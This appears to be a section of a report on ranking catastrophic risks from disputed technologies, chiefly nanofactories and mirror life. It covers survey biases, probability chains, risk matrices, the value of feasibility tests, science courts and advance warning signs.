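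Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers and warned that some may have meant zero. Leaving them out matters most for a disputed technology, because someone who thinks a weapon is impossible may well skip the question. Suppose five people answer 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 per cent, and two sceptics leave the space blank. The median is 5 per cent without the sceptics and 2 per cent if their blanks count as zeros.

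Pamlin and Armstrong (2015) chose the risks in *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* by searching the academic literature, checking the priorities of leading organisations and holding two workshops. They use "infinite impact" to mean the end of human life, or a collapse of civilisation into great suffering with no recovery. An event crosses the "infinite threshold" if it does enough damage to start a chain of events that could lead to an infinite impact.

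They gave nanotechnology a 0.8 per cent chance of crossing the threshold within 100 years and a 0.01 per cent chance of infinite impact. Nanotechnology ranked seventh of ten risks by its chance of crossing the threshold, but joint third of nine by its chance of infinite impact. These rankings count AI, which was given a range of 0 to 10 per cent, as first. Nuclear war was about six times as likely as nanotechnology to cross the threshold, but half as likely to have an infinite impact.

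Pamlin and Armstrong drew on existing estimates, which they described as very rough, and called their own figures placeholders. They gave no number for feasibility but thought it very unlikely that every known route to atomically precise manufacturing would fail. They were much more confident than Richard Jones or Philip Moriarty. Drexler was among the experts they thanked.

A single risk estimate, such as 0.8 per cent, can hide opposite opinions. One analyst might give a 95 per cent chance that the technology is feasible and a 0.84 per cent chance of catastrophe if it is. Another might give 10 per cent and 8 per cent. Both arrive at about 0.8 per cent, but if an experiment proved the technology feasible, the first analyst's estimate would barely change and the second's would rise tenfold.

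In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord did not estimate the risk from nanotechnology separately. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. If his table of estimates includes nanotechnology, it is part of the general entry for other human-caused risks, which he put at 1 in 50.

In *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2022), the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours rated the problem "sometimes recommended", below its top priorities. Only this one of the five rankings gives a separate figure for feasibility. It quotes the researcher Ben Snodin, who guessed that advanced nanotechnology had a 20 to 70 per cent chance of being possible in principle and a 4 to 5 per cent chance of arriving by 2040. The organisation gave no probability of catastrophe and was unsure whether the technology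 would do more good than harm.

Nanotechnology has since received less attention in risk assessments. RAND's 2024 assessment for the US government covers AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes, but not nanotechnology. No national or academic assessment of global risks from 2025 or 2026 seems to give molecular nanotechnology its own entry, although CBN published its mechanosynthesis results in those years.

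### Evidence or fashion

Some of this fall was justified. Predicted dates for the assembler passed without anyone building one, and Moriarty's group made little progress on diamond. Phoenix and Drexler explained in 2004 how a nanofactory could work without free-living replicators, which weakened the case for fearing an accident.

But doubts about feasibility can't explain the low figures from Pamlin and Armstrong, who thought the technology would almost certainly work. A comparison with the 2008 survey suggests a different explanation:

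| Risk | Extinction before 2100 (2008 survey) | Infinite impact within 100 years (2015) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology (weapons only in 2008) | 5% | 0.01% | 500-fold |
| Engineered pandemic or synthetic biology | 2% | 0.01% | 200-fold |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.005% | 200-fold |
| Natural pandemic | 0.05% | 0.0001% | 500-fold |
| AI | 5% | 0–10% | None clear |

Estimates for four very different risks fell by a factor of 200 to 500 in seven years, even though "infinite impact" covers more outcomes than extinction. Nothing that happened in those years could justify such a large fall in all four, so most of the change must have come from asking different people in a different way. Nanotechnology still ranked above nuclear war on this measure in 2015, but it no longer tied with AI.

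Attention also moved to other technologies. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) names nanotechnology among the technologies that could destroy humanity, but studies synthetic biology because it seems the most salient current danger and basic biology has advanced quickly. That rapid progress is a good reason to rank engineered pandemics higher, which may move nanofactories down the list. But it isn't evidence that nanofactories are infeasible, so it doesn't justify leaving them off.

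Nanofactories' fall in rank seems to result more from changes in method and attention than from new findings about the technology. An analyst starting a new ranking shouldn't treat its absence from recent lists as evidence that its risk is low.

### Experts disagree most about the extremes

Rankings of catastrophic risk depend on the least likely and most harmful outcomes, which are also the ones experts disagree about most. Clancy compared the forecasts of superforecasters and subject experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. The median superforecaster gave a 4 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the median expert gave about 10 per cent.

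Clancy used the forecasts to estimate the yearly risks that experts and superforecasters each expected from new biological dangers. The experts' figure was about 20 times the superforecasters' for deaths in general, and about 140 times for extinction. A ranking based on one group's forecasts could therefore look quite different from one based on the other's.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 272 experts who rated 24 AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. To rate harm over the next five years, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

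After three rounds, the median scores for expected harm clustered around the middle level, but the experts still disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was. They disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, than about risks such as cybercrime. A disputed technology also has no historical record, so more discussion may not settle its rank.

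The five risks with the highest average severity were almost tied:

| Risk from AI | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
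| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

All five intervals include a chance of 17 or 18 per cent, so the order within this group means little. The intervals describe uncertainty about the panel's average, and the individual experts' estimates varied more widely.

Saeri and colleagues had experts rate only the risks they knew about, so each risk had a different panel, with between 34 and 163 members. When all the experts picked their three main concerns from the whole list, overreliance on AI came eighth, although it was twentieth by severity. If nanotechnologists rated nanofactories and astronomers rated asteroids, part of the difference between the two scores would likewise come from differences between the raters.

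### A ranking of three hazards

These disagreements can affect the ranking. Suppose three hazards would do equal harm, so the analyst can rank them by probability alone. Hazard A is a disputed technology, B is an established one and C is a natural hazard.

The analyst estimates A with the probability chain, assigning a 30 per cent chance that the technology is feasible, a 20 per cent chance that somebody builds it within the period if it is feasible, and a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe if it is built. The result is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.3 per cent. A sceptic might defend 0.05, 0.05 and 0.01 for the three factors, and a worried expert 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2.

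| Hazard | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: disputed technology | 0.0025% | 0.3% | 7% |
| B: established technology | 0.3% | 0.8% | 3% |
| C: natural hazard | 0.005% | 0.01% | 0.02% |

The order is B, A, C on the central figures; A, B, C on the high figures; and B, C, A on the low figures. A, the disputed technology, ranges from first to last, while B and C each move by only one place. B always ranks above C, because even B's low figure is 15 times C's high figure.

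The disputed technology ranks second on the central figures, but this rank is also unstable because settling the dispute will change it. If the technology is impossible, its risk is zero and it ranks last. If it is feasible, its risk is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1 per cent, and it ranks first. Second is still the right rank for now, just as a bet on a fair coin is worth half the prize even though it pays everything or nothing.

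The analyst can also work out what would change the order. With the other central figures fixed, A overtakes B if the probability that A is feasible rises above 80 per cent, and drops below C if that probability falls below 1 per cent. A funder can compare these two numbers with what the experts say about the chemistry.

### Why multiplying the extremes exaggerates the range

The high figure for A is 2,800 times the low one. The low end is correct only if the sceptic is right about all three factors, and the high end only if the worried expert is. Both outcomes are unlikely if the doubts about the factors are independent.

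Suppose each factor has a 1 in 4 chance of taking its low value, a 1 in 2 chance of its central value and a 1 in 4 chance of its high value. The chance that all three are high is then 1 in 64, as is the chance that all three are low. Across the 27 possible combinations, the result lies between 0.01 and 3 per cent about 97 per cent of the time.

A computer simulation does the same with continuous ranges. It picks a random value for each factor, multiplies them, picks values for B and C, and records the order. After perhaps 10,000 repetitions, the analyst can count how often each hazard came first. In the simple version with 27 combinations, with B and C fixed at their central figures, the disputed technology comes first 17 per cent of the time, second 78 per cent, and last about 2 per cent. It ties with C in the remaining 3 per cent.

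The average of all these results is 0.62 per cent, about twice the central figure of 0.3 per cent, because the high combinations raise the average more than the low ones lower it. A ranking by expected value should use this average. If B's low, central and high figures have the same chances (1 in 4, 1 in 2 and 1 in 4), its average is about 1.2 per cent, so it still ranks first.

But the three factors may not be independent. If many more chemical reactions prove reliable than Smalley expected, a nanofactory is more likely to be feasible, and it will probably arrive sooner and make more kinds of weapon. If the factors always move together, so that all are low, central or high at once, the average for A, the disputed technology, rises to 1.9 per cent and A ranks first. Before running a simulation, the analyst should ask which discoveries would change several factors at once. A simulation that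 ignores these links will give too narrow a range and possibly the wrong order.

### One list, rank ranges or a separate class

A single ordered list is the easiest for a funder to use, but a reader who sees the disputed technology in second place may assume that it is a medium-sized risk, when it is probably either large or zero.

Another option is to give each hazard a range of ranks. In the example, A would be 1–3, B would be 1–2 and C would be 2–3. This shows the dispute and suits cases like the AI survey, where five risks are too close to separate. But a rank of 1–3 in a list of three is useless by itself. The analyst can make it more informative by adding how likely each position is, for example that A comes first in 17 per cent of cases.

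The analyst could also put A in a separate class for hazards whose rank depends on feasibility. The main list would contain only B and C, with a note that A would rank above both if it were feasible. The funder could then see what is worth finding out, but A would also be easy to ignore. Critics could remove almost any danger from the main list by disputing one link in the argument for it. Pamlin and Armstrong point out that the worst effects of nuclear war depend on whether a nuclear winter would occur and how severe it would be, but few people would move nuclear war to a separate class for that reason.

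It seems best to keep every hazard in one list, ordered by average probability, and to note the conditions that would change the rank of any disputed hazard. The entry for A could read: "A ranks second. It would rank first if the chance of feasibility were above 80 per cent, and last if it were below 1 per cent." The funder can then act on the order and see what the disagreement is about.

### Ranking hazards and ranking actions

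Where a funder should spend money depends on tractability and neglect as well as the size of each hazard. Tractability is how much of the risk extra work would remove, and neglect is how little work other people are already doing on it.

Suppose a $10 million grant could remove a tenth of the risk from A, a hundredth of the risk from B or half of the risk from C. It would lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.03, 0.008 or 0.005 percentage points respectively. The money would be best spent on A, the disputed technology, even though B, the established one, is more dangerous.

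Neglect matters because the first projects in a field usually achieve more than later ones. Suppose doubling the yearly spending on any hazard removes a tenth of its risk. If people spend $1 million a year on A and $1 billion on B, another $1 million doubles the budget for A and lowers its risk by 0.03 percentage points. The same money would lower the risk from B by only about 0.0001 points. But this calculation assumes the money can buy something useful, which is often the main doubt about a technology nobody has built.

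80,000 Hours reported that only about one full-time person was working on nanotechnology strategy in 2022, and thought there should be at least two or three. But it was unsure what those people should do, and warned that drawing attention to the technology might speed up its development. Its "sometimes recommended" rating therefore reflects the available work as well as the danger, and does not imply a low estimate of the risk.

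Another reason it gave for waiting was that there would probably be warning signs, such as companies forming to do the research. One such company, CBN, already existed, although the field still looked inactive in the scientific literature. People may not notice such a warning, which makes waiting for one less attractive.

Some published lists choose risks partly by whether anyone can act on them, without making this obvious. Pamlin and Armstrong left out dangers that nobody can do anything about, such as a gamma-ray burst from a nearby star. This is sensible for a list meant to encourage action, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the missing dangers are smaller than the ones included.

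Saeri and colleagues, by contrast, asked how dangerous the risks were but not which would be easiest to reduce. They also asked experts to imagine that governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. In that scenario, the estimated chance of catastrophe fell most for risks where it had started relatively high. For competition between developers or states, for example, it fell by about 10 percentage points to 7 per cent. This may mean that these risks are easier to control, but larger risks also have further to fall, and the survey could not separate these explanations.

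An experiment to test whether nanofactories are feasible could be worth funding if the result would change how the rest of the budget is spent, even though the experiment would not reduce any risk by itself.

### Common faults

It is easy to count the same doubt twice when using the figures from 80,000 Hours. Snodin's estimate of a 4 to 5 per cent chance of arrival by 2040 already allows for the possibility that the technology cannot work. Someone who takes the midpoints and multiplies 4.5 per cent by a 45 per cent chance of feasibility gets about 2 per cent, less than half of Snodin's estimate. Before using the chain of probabilities, the analyst should divide 4.5 by 45, which gives a 10 per cent chance of arrival if the technology is feasible.

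Lists also mix estimates that cover different periods. Pamlin and Armstrong gave extreme climate change, nuclear war and pandemics the same 5 per cent chance of crossing the infinite threshold, but the climate figure covers 200 years and the others cover 100. If the climate risk were the same every year, its 100-year figure would be about 2.5 per cent. It would be lower if most of the danger came in the second century.

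Adding up overlapping entries can count the same deaths twice. Sandberg and Bostrom listed nuclear wars separately and also included them in "all wars". Nanotechnology weapons could also kill people in a war, so some respondents may have counted those deaths in two rows. The analyst should say which row such deaths belong to before asking for estimates.

A more serious mistake is to rank catastrophic risks with a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. The analyst puts each hazard in a cell, and hazards in the cells towards one corner, usually coloured red, get priority. Governments and companies like these charts because they are quick to make and easy to read.

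In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox found that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Many of the other pairs share a cell, although one hazard may be far worse than the other. For example, if one probability band runs from 0.1 to 1 per cent, A and B share a cell on their central figures, although B is nearly three times as likely.

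A matrix can also put two hazards in the wrong order. Suppose the next likelihood band runs from 1 to 10 per cent, and one severity band covers everything from 100 million to a billion deaths. A hazard with a 1.1 per cent chance of killing 110 million people has an expected toll of about 1.2 million. Another with a 0.9 per cent chance of killing 900 million has an expected toll of about 8 million. The matrix rates the first hazard higher because it is in a higher likelihood band and the same severity band.

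Cox showed that a risk matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random when more severe hazards are less frequent. Catastrophic risks often follow that pattern, since events that kill a billion people are rarer than events that kill a million.

A matrix suits a disputed technology especially badly because it shows each risk as a single dot. With bands that each cover a factor of ten, the range for A in the example runs from below 0.01 per cent to the band between 1 and 10 per cent. Whoever places the dot decides the question of feasibility without having to give a reason. A table with low, central and high values for each factor takes little more space and lets other people find the number they disagree with.

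## Testing feasibility and revising the ranking

The rank of a disputed technology depends heavily on whether the technology is feasible, so a funder may do better to investigate feasibility before committing the rest of the budget. The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before deciding.

### When a test is worth paying for

In the earlier example with three hazards, the disputed technology A ranked second, with a 0.3 per cent chance of catastrophe, behind the established technology B, with 0.8 per cent. A test that settled whether A was feasible would move it either to first place, with a risk of 1 per cent, or to last.

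Suppose a grant could remove half the risk from A or a fifth of the risk from B. The table shows how much each option would lower the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points.

| Plan | If A is feasible (30%) | If A is impossible (70%) | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend on A now | 0.50 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Spend on B now | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Test A, then choose | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

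Testing first is much better than starting countermeasures against A at once, because the funder never spends the grant countering a machine that cannot exist. If a smaller grant removes proportionally less risk, the test is worth funding as long as it costs less than about 39 per cent of the grant. This assumes the countermeasures will still work after the delay.

A test that could change the ranking may still be worth little or nothing, though. If the grant could remove a tenth of the risk from either hazard, testing first would raise the expected reduction only from 0.08 to 0.086 points, so the test would be worth at most 7 per cent of the grant. If the grant could remove only a hundredth of the risk from A, the funder should spend it on B whatever the test showed, so the test would be worth nothing for that decision.

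Real tests are often inconclusive. Suppose an experiment has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding if A is feasible and no chance if A is impossible. A success would show that A is feasible, but a failure would lower the probability of feasibility only from 30 to about 15 per cent. With the figures in the table, this experiment would have 60 per cent of the value of a perfect test. An experiment has almost no value if both sides expect the same result. This is probably true of placing another hundred carbon pairs on silicon, since CBN's researchers have already placed nearly 200.

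A test can also do harm by making a dangerous technology more likely to arrive. Suppose that, if A is feasible, what people learn from the experiment raises its chance of arriving from 20 to 40 per cent. A's risk is then 2 per cent, and a grant that halves it leaves 1 per cent, the same as with no test and no grant. B gets no money, so the total risk is higher than it would have been without the test. If A turns out to be impossible, the funder spends the grant on B, as it would have done anyway, and the test has made no difference.

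Open Philanthropy was highly uncertain whether faster progress towards atomically precise manufacturing would be desirable, and wanted to weigh the risks and benefits before funding it. Testing feasibility through calculations and reviews of existing evidence avoids much of the risk of advancing a dangerous technology. For example, a calculation ruled out a radio death ray without showing anyone how to build one.

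### Reviews, science courts and experiments

Commissioning a review is the most obvious way to settle a technical dispute, but whoever commissions it chooses the question. The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, reported in 2004 that an earlier version of the 2003 American nanotechnology bill called for an evaluation of molecular manufacturing, with a timeline and a research agenda if possible. The final version called only for a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible, which chemists had already shown. An official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, admitted to a reporter that the group had asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove the original study.

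The officials running the federal programme were not keen either, and considered Drexler's ideas "too far out" to merit a feasibility study, according to *Let the nanotech wars begin*, published by the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded. But even a well-worded request might not have produced a clear answer, since the National Research Council's 2006 review was inconclusive for lack of experiments.

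In 1967 the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a more formal procedure, which journalists later named the science court. *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010) explains that Kantrowitz distrusted advisory committees because their members often had preconceived ideas and little public accountability. He wanted scientists on each side to argue the facts before judges who were not advocates, and to leave moral and political questions to others. Critics called the plan naive or authoritarian.

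A task force under President Gerald Ford worked out a procedure for a science court, and by January 1977 the leaders of the main American scientific societies had endorsed an experiment. Jimmy Carter then took office with other priorities, and the experiment did not go ahead. People later suggested a science court for a dispute over a high-voltage power line in Minnesota, but it was never held.

Smaller trials did go ahead, and Mazur (1993) describes several in *The Science Court*. Mazur, who had helped to design the procedure, refereed the opening stages of one about whether the electromagnetic fields around power lines were a health hazard. The opposing scientists had testified at the same hearings but had never discussed their disagreements directly. One side listed its factual claims, the other objected that they were vague and untestable, and the first side rewrote them. Kantrowitz ran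 similar hearings at universities on chemical pollution at Love Canal and on missile defence.

In these trials, the two sides disagreed about fewer facts than anyone had expected. Nobody could resolve the remaining disagreements at the time, usually for lack of data. Mazur therefore decided that the judges were unnecessary and that a referee could help both sides write a list of agreed facts and a list of disputed ones. He also noticed that the side losing the political argument always wanted to take part, while the winning side had to be prodded.

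Mazur was judging his own invention, and not everyone shared his enthusiasm. In a letter titled *Science Court*, in The Scientist, a participant in a hearing on global warming policy for the World Bank recalls coming away "much discouraged" and describes the hearing as litigious and adversarial. But Mazur's observations fit the nanotechnology dispute well. Drexler, who had little official support, twice asked for an independent review, while the industry group helped to remove one. A referee could also have had Drexler and Smalley sign a list of points they already agreed on. The number of reliable reactions would have remained in dispute, because nobody in 2003 had the data to settle it.

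In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler promoted a similar procedure called a fact forum, a structured, refereed debate between experts to establish what they know and where they disagree. It has had little more success than the science court. A contributor to a discussion on the Foresight Institute's website wrote that science courts "don't seem to have taken off", and that people need policy recommendations as well as agreement on facts.

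In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together on a study or statement instead of arguing before an audience. A public dialogue about the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme of the 1980s, was fairly close to this. Weisberg's *Scientists in SDI Debate Look for Middle Ground* describes how a mediator asked two physicists to state their views and then look for points of agreement. One thought the country spent too much on defence and the other thought the spending was justified, but they agreed that the programme's level of funding was unwarranted. This is encouraging, although it is easier to agree about a budget than about whether a machine can work.

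Small experiments have the best record of testing feasibility. In one afternoon, Szilard and Zinn used a gram of radium to show that a chain reaction was plausible, and the Argonne team's X-ray test cast serious doubt on the hafnium bomb. But each experiment tested a single effect that the whole technology depended on. A nanofactory depends on many separate achievements, so no single result is likely to prove it feasible.

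It therefore seems best to start with a referee and two lists, which cost little, and then pay for an experiment on the most important disputed item. Before the experiment, both sides should write down what result they expect and how much a different result would change their minds. For the nanofactory, a good experiment would be to try building a small, stiff, three-dimensional part, because critics doubt that enough reactions exist to make one.

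### Writing warning signs in advance

If a test is too expensive or dangerous, the analyst can wait for evidence from other people's work. Deciding in advance which results would matter helps, because otherwise supporters can call any result a breakthrough and critics can always say that the real difficulty lies elsewhere.

A useful warning sign has a number anyone can check and a response somebody has already agreed to make. This table gives an example for nanofactories, with thresholds set by judgement.

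| Measure | Position in 2026 | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | About 7 in 100 carbon placements fail | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 steps leave an uncorrected error | Commission a new technical review |
| Speed of one device | Probably well below one operation a second | 1,000 operations a second | Recalculate how fast a factory could copy itself, and draft controls |
| Operating temperature | 4 K for placing carbon | Room temperature | Find out which companies and governments could use the method |
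| Making its own parts | No known example | A machine makes and fits a working replacement for one of its moving parts | Start international talks and fund defences |

At the error rate in the table, most parts that need 1,000 steps would come out perfect. The speed matters because it determines how quickly a factory could be copied. In the earlier example of a factory with 10 billion atoms for every device, 1,000 operations a second per device would be enough to copy the factory in about four months, compared with less than three hours at Drexler's rate.

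Temperature is the weakest of these signs, since a factory could refrigerate its machinery. A machine that makes its own parts is the strongest, because rapid copying depends on it. A combination of signs would be more worrying than any one alone. For example, a very accurate machine that performed one operation a minute would be a useful laboratory instrument, but it could not produce weapons in large numbers.

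The analyst should also estimate how much a sign would change the ranking. In the three-hazard example, A passes B only if the probability that A is feasible rises from 30 to more than 80 per cent. A single sign could raise it that far only if the sign were more than nine times as likely to appear if A is feasible as if A is impossible. A sign four times as likely would raise the probability to 63 per cent, which would justify further work but leave B in first place.

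The estimate should fall if a sign fails to appear. Suppose the analyst gives a sign an even chance of appearing within ten years if A is feasible, and no chance otherwise. If ten years pass without it, the probability of feasibility should fall from 30 to about 18 per cent. An analyst who raises the probability when signs appear but never lowers it when they don't will eventually become convinced that almost any technology is feasible. The fall should be smaller if hardly anyone was trying to develop A, so the list should also record how much people are spending on it.

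### How much warning there would be

Warning signs are useful only if they appear early enough before the danger. In 2015 Open Philanthropy reported that the people it interviewed thought a close observer would be extremely unlikely to be surprised by a sudden increase in dangerous capabilities, unless a government developed the technology in secret. They disagreed about how plausible such a secret project was. Open Philanthropy still listed how much warning there would be as a question for further research.

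CBN's project partly supports this judgement. The Canadian government announced its investment more than six years before the first results came out, and those results were still far from dangerous. A close observer could have had plenty of warning, but only by reading more than scientific journals.

The people interviewed in 2015 were probably imagining research at roughly human speed. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Epoch AI, July 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra's prediction that a vast population of superhuman AIs could develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, finds it plausible that AI will improve very quickly once it automates AI research, but complains that people have thought hard about how capable AIs might become and very little about how difficult particular technologies are to build.

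It proposes three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely.
2. State assumptions about the AIs, such as how many there are, how fast they work and what physical equipment they control.
3. Estimate how long they would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

Researchers could then change the assumptions to see which ones matter. Suppose a nanofactory needs 15 more years of design and 5 years of experiments at human speed. If AIs did the design 100 times faster but the experiments still took five years, the project would need just over five years. If AIs also did the experiments ten times faster, it would need about eight months, and someone who checked the warning signs once a year could miss the whole project.

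To address the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence will do, Epoch AI suggests starting with AIs that only match top human experts. If a billion of those could build a nanofactory within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If they couldn't, the reasons would help people find the source of their disagreement.

Another objection is that detailed engineering studies of future technologies never work. Epoch AI's best counterexample is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 calculation that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space but gunpowder could not. Epoch AI admits that it chose successful examples to make the point and that the failures might look much worse.

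The proposal shows that the 2015 judgement depends on an assumption about speed that looks much less safe now. It does not show that the judgement was wrong, because nobody has yet made such an estimate for a nanofactory. Until someone does, analysts should check the signs every few months, especially those involving physical equipment. AIs could design a machine without publishing anything, but somebody would probably still have to buy microscopes and specially made molecules to test it.

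### Mirror life and early restraint

For some technologies, waiting for a warning sign may be too dangerous. Mirror life is a hypothetical form of life built from mirror images of the molecules in all known organisms. Scientists fear that mirror bacteria could evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and spread without natural predators. Scientists first warned in 1992 against trying to create mirror life, according to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026).

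In December 2024 an international group of scientists published a warning about mirror life in the journal Science, along with a technical report. According to the US Congressional Research Service (2025), they called for a moratorium and a public dialogue on whether, or how, to pursue related research. The Service also notes that mirror life was not technically feasible at the time, and that some scientists thought it was more than ten years away and would need a large investment.

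The dispute about the feasibility of mirror life is mostly about engineering and timing. RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (November 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to develop it in ten to 30 years. Ireland reports that no research group is known to be trying, although the European Union, the United States and China have all funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019.

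The Hastings Center's *Mirror life, artificial wombs, MAHA & chronic disease* (2025), a newsletter from a bioethics institute, describes a reply to the calls for a ban. Gregory Kaebnick and colleagues argued instead for weighing risks against benefits, so that scientists could avoid the harms that prompted those calls and still pursue the useful research. Mirror-image molecules are not alive and may make longer-lasting drugs, so a ban that covered them would hinder research into those drugs.

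The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. The Carnegie Endowment's Mirror Life Policy Working Group, whose four chairs include senior scientists from Europe and China, aims to prevent mirror life while guiding beneficial work on mirror molecules. The difficult question is where to draw the line between that work and work that could lead to mirror life.

In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue for acting early because there are few reliable warning signs and containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They want the United States to commit to never developing mirror life, even if it suspects others of doing so, and to work with China and other scientific powers on shared restraint. They think secrecy would be unworkable and would increase mistrust.

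This is a stronger case for early restraint than the one for nanofactories. A single mirror organism might multiply by itself, whereas a nanofactory would first need years of visible improvements in speed and accuracy, at least at the human pace of research. A direct test also has a different value for mirror life, because the only conclusive way to show that it is feasible is to create it, which is what people want to prevent.

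In March 2026 the United Nations Secretary-General's scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, and that further progress could widen the range of people able to attempt it. The Carnegie group was still preparing its recommendations in June. Cobb (2026) reports in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the White House released a policy in July that assesses research by its possible consequences instead of relying on a limited list of pathogens. This approach could be useful for organisms that do not exist yet, since nobody can put them on such a list.

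There has also been some work on detection. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which supports discussion of these risks, asked the National Academies to hold a workshop. The workshop's proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), include the question of which tools could detect mirror organisms. In November, Nield reported a possible method in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (2026). Better detection could provide some of the missing warning, but it would help much less if the organisms had already spread before anyone found them.

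### What publicity does to research

Publicising a danger can bring money and attention to a technology while making it harder to study whether the danger is real, as happened with nanotechnology. *The New Atlantis* argues that American politicians funded the field largely because they believed in Drexler's ambitious vision. During the debate on the 2003 bill, one congressman spoke of moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication". The resulting programme was worth nearly $3.7 billion over four years, but none of that money was for studying Drexler's proposals.

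Companies selling more modest products, such as stain-resistant trousers, had good reason to keep their distance from Drexler's ideas, because environmental activists were becoming worried and some critics wanted a moratorium on all nanotechnology research. The president of the NanoBusiness Alliance dismissed the ideas of Drexler and his supporters as "comic relief". But if the industry thought the fears were baseless, the feasibility study was its best chance to show it.

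In a later edition of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler wrote that the book had shaped research partly through "reactions, misconceptions, reactions to misconceptions". He is not a neutral source, and Smalley would have blamed Drexler's own warnings. Whoever was at fault, the argument about frightening the public made it harder to investigate the chemistry. Open Philanthropy heard that many people who study responsible innovation regard the episode as a cautionary tale against focusing on technologies in the distant future.

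The warning about mirror life has so far had a better reception, probably partly because it came with a detailed technical report. People have responded with workshops and policy groups rather than a quarrel over whether anyone should examine the question. But publicity could still backfire. Kalra and colleagues warn that some people might pursue mirror life because they think they could control it as a weapon, and that careless statements by the United States could start a competition.

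Publicising the disputed technical claims about nanofactories, and the experiments that could settle them, would probably be safer than publicising grey goo. Chemists can investigate whether a given set of reactions is enough to build a stiff part without first taking a position on whether nanofactories could end the world.
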